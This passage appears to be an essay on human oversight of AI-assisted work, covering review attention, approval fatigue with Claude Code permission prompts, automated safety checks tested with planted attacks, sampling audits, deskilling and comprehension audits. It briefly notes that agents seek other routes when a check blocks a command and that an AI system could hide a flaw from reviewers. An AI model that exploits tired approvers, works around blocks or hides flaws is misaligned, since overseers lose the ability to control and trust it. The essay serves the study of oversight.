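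Outside the high-volume accounts, reviewers wrote roughly twice as many comments per month in June 2026 as in early 2024, but the amount of code they reviewed had grown almost fivefold. The sample also contained more active projects by then, so each reviewer didn't necessarily face five times as much code. In a narrower comparison of 337 regular contributors, the typical one submitted nearly three times as much code as before.

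Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A careful reader who finds nothing wrong may not leave any, and better code needs fewer. AI reviewers may have taken over the small corrections, and the study didn't count their comments as human ones. The line counts also include automatically generated files that nobody would normally read.

Part of the decline comes from larger pull requests. The average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on each one fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. Reviewers may have overlooked little if the extra lines were mostly routine, but if those lines were as likely as others to contain mistakes, each mistake received much less scrutiny. The study didn't measure bugs, so it can't show which is true.

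The figures for high-volume accounts should be read with even more caution. In projects active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, so most of the overall fall to 20% comes from projects that were newer or less active earlier. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume, not AI use, and some may submit routine updates that need little review. But these accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%, so the least reviewed work was also becoming more common.

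### Approval fatigue

Some AI agents ask a person's permission before they act. Claude Code, for example, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so the percentage alone doesn't prove that people were inattentive. The same users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval. Plans probably contain more to disagree with than single commands do, but the difference suggests that people are willing to object when a request seems worth their time.

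Many users had stopped answering Claude's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude not to ask again about commands.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. At some point in each session, Anthropic included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

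The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The drop from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect who was still being tested, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which gave it a reason to prefer a low score for people. Still, the score is so low that the procedure is probably inadequate even after allowing for these doubts.

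The commands were short and clearly dangerous, so the testers' mistakes probably had little to do with a lack of expertise. They could have understood the commands if they had read them. Anyone who relies on a human approval as evidence of safety therefore needs to know how many other approvals that person gave that day.

### Reviewers that don't get tired

An automated check can examine every request equally closely. Anthropic's check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and this rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

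Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the check by planting attacks in records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The 7% figure includes attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the check to known attacks.

AI can also review the code itself. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase before it merges. Anthropic ran this reviewer on earlier changes and estimated that it could have stopped about a third of the bugs that had caused incidents on its chatbot website, claude.ai. These bugs were harder to catch than ordinary ones, since they had all slipped past the company's existing checks, but the reviewer would still have let about two-thirds of them reach users.

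The result may not apply to Anthropic's current code. The company describes the reviewer as catching its engineers' mistakes, but Claude now writes most of the code, and a reviewer built on the same model may miss the same mistakes that Claude missed when writing it. A new retrospective limited to bugs in Claude-written code would show how large that problem is.

False alarms matter too, because they send work back to people. Suppose agents issue 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and an automated check blocks nine of the ten along with 1% of the safe ones. A person who investigates every alarm has 109 commands to review instead of 10,000, but 100 of the 109 alarms are false. After enough false alarms, she may begin to dismiss them as automatically as the testers approved commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often its check blocks safe commands. When the check blocks a command, Claude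 usually looks for another way to do the task and asks the user only if it can't find one, so many false alarms will never reach a person.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. That advice fits the evidence better than asking them to approve everything. Neely similarly recommends fewer approval requests, a short list of actions that a person must always approve, and a second check by a different system. A person who gets three requests a day instead of three hundred has a reasonable chance of reading them.

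### Choosing what to read

An overseer who can't read everything can still estimate how much of the work is bad by thoroughly reading a random sample. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen changes and find no serious defects, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all changes contain one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). This holds whether the company merged 30,000 changes or three million, so the estimate doesn't require more reviewing as output grows. The damage might still grow, because 1% of three million is 30,000 defective changes. The sample is also very unlikely to include an isolated act of sabotage.

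Reviewers can catch more defects with the same effort by starting with the riskiest work. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month and has time to read 700 properly. Five hundred of the 10,000 affect its security systems, and 20 of those have serious defects. The other 9,500 include 38 with serious defects. If thorough reading finds every defect, a random sample of 700 will find about four on average. Reading all 500 security changes and a random 200 of the others will find about 21.

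The second method depends on knowing which changes affect security. If the AI system that wrote a change also describes it, the company has the same problem the US aviation regulator had with Boeing, whose description of the 737 MAX helped determine which parts the regulator examined closely. The random 200 provide some protection, because reviewers may find that changes labelled minor are more dangerous than they seemed.

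Chan and colleagues propose using samples to measure oversight. A company would randomly select code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how a training run was monitored, then record what kind of human review each received and how much AI helped with the review. It would add any defects discovered later, with their severity and the date of discovery. Over time, the company could see how often serious defects got past review and how long they went unnoticed.

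Such records could easily mislead the company if it simply compared thoroughly reviewed changes with the rest. Reviewers spend longer on difficult changes, which probably also have more defects, so careful review might appear to cause bugs. The company could avoid this by choosing at random which changes get a thorough review. If a ten-minute review then let through as many serious defects as no review, the company would know those ten minutes were wasted.

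The method also depends on someone eventually finding the defects. Later tests and complaints reveal a crash quickly, but a subtly wrong conclusion from an experiment may never be noticed. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may catch human mistakes better than AI mistakes, which would make AI-written work appear to have fewer defects than it does. They also warn that companies may define defects and human review differently, which would make their results hard to compare, and may be reluctant to publish figures that reveal poor oversight.

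They also propose using software to record how researchers divide their time, including how long they spend reviewing AI-generated work. This would help to interpret the results. Employees may object to being tracked, and time at a screen doesn't prove that someone was thinking. But if a company knew that its reviewers had four minutes for each change and needed ten to understand it, it would have a warning before any defects appeared. It could then slow the agents down, give the reviewers more time, or stop counting their approvals as a safeguard.

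## Keeping expertise on the overseer's side

Overseers can manage with surprisingly little knowledge, but they always need some. A bank supervisor has to know that a loan's interest rate is a clue to its risk. Someone has to read the definitions in a machine-checked proof, and Gujarat's pollution board needed a second team that could operate the instruments. An overseer without such knowledge has to hire or train experts and then keep them in practice. AI companies compete for the same experts, and AI tools may weaken the skills of those who stay.

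### Directors who know too little

A company's board oversees its executives. Outside directors, who have no other tie to the company, are freer to challenge the chief executive than insiders are, but they know less about the business. After Enron collapsed, US stock exchanges began requiring most of a listed company's directors to be independent. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used the new rules to test whether outsiders help. This is normally hard to tell because a company may add outsiders in response to poor results. The rules forced some companies to add them regardless of results, while others already complied.

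To estimate how costly it was for an outsider to learn about a company, they looked at financial analysts' profit forecasts. If many analysts followed the company, agreed with one another and turned out to be right, information was probably cheap. An early draft by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) covers 2,897 companies and gives the size of the effects. They compared companies whose share of outside directors differed by one standard deviation:

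| Cost of information | Difference in yearly return on assets with more outsiders | Difference in market value relative to book value |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 percentage points higher | 11% higher |
| High | 2.2 percentage points lower | 17.8% lower |

For a company with $1 billion of assets, that is $16 million more or $22 million less a year. Across all companies the two effects cancelled out, which may be why earlier researchers found so little. The published article reports the same pattern.

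Companies that analysts find hard to predict differ in other ways too, and some may have been heading for worse results anyway. Duchin and colleagues adjusted for size, age and debt, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If they are right, an independent overseer who can't get information may do more harm than a less independent one who can. Directors of a leading AI company would probably find information hard to get, since much of what they would need to know is secret, technical and only months old.

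### Legislatures and their staff

Legislators rarely have time to become experts, so they employ people who are. *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower, 2016) uses the number of executive orders to study whether such staff help the US Congress restrain presidents. A president who faces a hostile Congress has a reason to bypass it by issuing orders, and Congress has a reason to resist. Before the mid-1940s, presidents issued more orders when the opposing party controlled Congress than when their own party did, but afterwards they issued fewer.

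Bolton and Thrower attribute the reversal to Congress's greater capacity, including the permanent professional staff its committees gained through a 1946 reform. The timing fits their explanation, but the Second World War and the growth of federal agencies changed the presidency in the same years, and one turning point isn't enough to separate these causes. Issuing fewer orders also doesn't necessarily mean that a president issues better ones.

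Congress later gave up some of its expertise. Its Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, wrote about 750 studies on subjects from polygraph tests to missile defence. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which then had about 140 permanent staff and cost some $20 million a year. Critics said its studies took too long to be useful and duplicated work done elsewhere. The House also cut its committee staff by a third.

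No one can say which laws would have been better if the office had survived, but the loss was slow to reverse. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, began a trial of technology assessments in 2002 but didn't set up a dedicated science and technology team until 2019. The law that created the original office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it, though it would then have to find the staff.

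### Competing with AI companies for staff

Governments that want to examine AI systems must compete with AI companies for staff. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Anthropic commonly advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco at salaries above $300,000, plus shares. For 2024, Congress allotted up to $10 million to the UK institute's American counterpart, then called the AI Safety Institute and now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The full amount would pay about 33 engineers at $300,000 if none of it went to computers. The EU's AI Office had just over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy specialists, to enforce rules for the whole European market.

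Some experts accept lower pay for public work. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, left Google DeepMind for the UK institute and became its chief scientist. A regulator may need only a few people like that if they can direct others and recognise a bad answer. But a few resignations can remove most of a small group's expertise. Private evaluators such as METR have the same difficulty, and hiring them doesn't increase the total number of experts.

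Companies may also have trouble keeping expertise on the overseer's side. They already employ the people who understand their systems best, but those people hand over most of their work to AI.

### Losing a skill by not using it

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by practising it, and automation takes that practice away. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same now happens to people who supervise AI agents. The better the system becomes, the less practice they get, and they are least prepared when they have to step in.

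Mitchell and colleagues also worry that when overseers no longer notice mistakes, their approval may teach the next system to make the same mistakes. This effect is plausible but unmeasured.

Direct evidence that experts lose skills to AI is scarce. The 2026 medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found it in only one study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They studied colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it in some procedures but not others. When working without the software, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before it arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

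That is a fall of about a fifth, and it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for instance by looking less actively because they were used to waiting for a mark to appear.

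The researchers told The Hospitalist that they were surprised by the larger fall in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Luck could produce that pattern, because a centre that happened to have three unusually good months would tend to see its rate fall afterwards, regardless of the software. Luck would not explain why the average across all four centres fell.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

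| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanished after adjustment for differences between their patients.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still used the software on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians also got no benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it and may have had little to lose when it was removed.

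The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during their roughly two years in the trial, and their improvement could have hidden any harm from the software. The same problem affects the study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in detection without the software over three years. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years anyway.

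Neither trial tested whether doctors notice what the software misses, which is the more important skill for oversight. A doctor who finds fewer growths when working alone might still catch the software's mistakes, or might miss those in particular.

### Never acquiring the skill

Unlike experienced doctors, who had a skill to lose, a beginner who learns a job with AI may never develop the judgment needed to supervise it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

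Programmers who had the AI assistant scored 50% on average, while those without it scored 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check an AI system's code. Programmers without the assistant had made more errors of their own, typically three instead of one, and had to work out what was wrong.

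How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their screens and sorted most of them into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
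| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the programmers who asked for explanations may have been more curious or able to begin with. Only the assignment to the two halves of the experiment was random.

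The experiment also lasted about an hour, while people learn a profession over years. The participants received a flat fee and had little reason to care about Trio. The researchers did not compare the assistant with a helpful colleague, who might have had the same effect. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Today's agents can do such tasks with much less involvement from the user, so Shen and Tamkin expect them to interfere more with learning.

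More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the problem may affect anyone who has to learn something new, including nearly everyone in AI research.

A shortage of people who can check AI systems' work would take years to appear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that companies are giving AI the routine tasks that new programmers used to learn from. The companies then need fewer beginners and teach less to the ones they hire. A beginner who misses this training in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 to 2035, so a company could look well staffed until then while its supply of future reviewers shrinks.

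*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes assigning work partly for its value as training. An AI agent would help a junior employee with a task and gradually withdraw as the employee improved. But the employer pays for the slower work now and may lose the trained employee to a competitor later. Regulators have intervened to maintain skills where failures can kill people. Reactor operators in the United States must pass an operating test every year, and in 2013 the country's aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. No regulator requires anything similar of people who supervise AI research.

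### Comprehension audits

By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, according to the company's figures. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. The person doesn't have to understand how Claude did it. One Anthropic employee said, "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why."

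*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, in which Bodkin and colleagues quote that remark, proposes testing whether people still understand the work they approve. An auditor, ideally from outside but working inside the company for months, selects a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, a new dataset, or an experiment and its conclusions. The auditor studies it privately, then calls in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to the oral examination for a doctorate.

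Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They have to explain the design, how the code behaves, when it fails and why they made their choices. They must also disclose anything they learned only after approving the work. Each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which the whole field understands poorly.

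The auditor then gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company may not release any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditor has verified that someone understands it. A team that misses the meeting faces the same restrictions until it attends. If failures recur, the team loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, and the company may not punish individuals for failing.

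Auditors can't examine every piece of research, so they sample it. If a proportion p of the work would fail an audit, n random audits will find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is a quarter, 17 audits give a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). Bodkin and colleagues call 17 a modest number for three months. But a company where no one adequately understands a quarter of the research is already in serious trouble. At a failure rate of 5%, 17 audits would find a failure only 58% of the time, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. If all 17 pieces pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%.

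The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If well-rehearsed answers fool them half the time, the chance of detection at a 25% failure rate falls from 99% to 90%. The method therefore still works with mediocre auditors when understanding has collapsed, but it has much less margin for missed failures when understanding has only begun to decline. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to look for warning signs as well, such as code that people approved after very little review.

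### Objections to the audits

Staff have an obvious reason to prepare or cheat. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after the researchers made the rule more explicit. The researchers solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. Short notice also makes it hard to study months of work, and face-to-face follow-up questions make it hard to recite AI-written answers.

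The promise not to punish anyone may also be hard to keep. An engineer whose answers delay a major release will know how much the delay cost the company, and so will the engineer's manager. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that audits could also make scapegoats of people who never had real control over the AI system's work, and respond that the company, not the individual, has to fix the problem.

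A more basic objection is that human understanding may not be worth preserving. If an automated reviewer catches more bugs than an engineer does, a company could reasonably prefer the reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues reply that no one has yet shown that AI systems can be trusted to supervise AI research without people, and that developers should keep people involved until someone does. That answer is reasonable, but a researcher who can explain an experiment perfectly may still overlook a flaw that an AI system has hidden in it. Passing the audit therefore shows only that a person could have objected to something.

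The proposal also needs auditors who know as much as specialists in the work they examine. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a first trial of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, and the company's staff only about 150 hours. So it would take little of an AI company's time but would occupy scarce experts whom both companies and governments want to hire.

No company had tried comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal. A trial could measure how much the audits cost and how often two auditors agree on a grade. But if the auditors found no gaps in understanding, the company couldn't tell whether its staff understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions. To find out, the company could plant errors in a few pieces of research, as the *BMJ* did to test its reviewers.

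The audits might help even if they caught nobody. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. Researchers who know they may have to explain an experiment have a similar reason to read it beforehand.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already describes what human overseers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, should be able to do. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret output, disregard or reverse decisions, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware that they may trust the system too much. When a system identifies someone from a distance by face or another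 physical trait, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These are sensible conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that overseers need both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the power to act on it. It warns that a badly designed arrangement can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means to do so. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether anyone can meet these demands at every decision. A recruiter who has to assess two hundred automated rejections in a morning may have the right training and a working stop button but too little time to think about each case.

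The main difference between Article 14 and a comprehension audit is that the audit tests the overseers and stops the work if they fail. A developer can comply with Article 14 by building a system that a competent person could oversee, and the act does not specify how much that person must understand or require a test. Article 14 also does not cover most of the internal work that Bodkin and colleagues want to audit, because the act generally exempts research and development on systems that are not yet on the market.

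Article 14 of the act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed the delay in 2026. Many of the people who will have to oversee those systems are now learning their professions with AI assistants.
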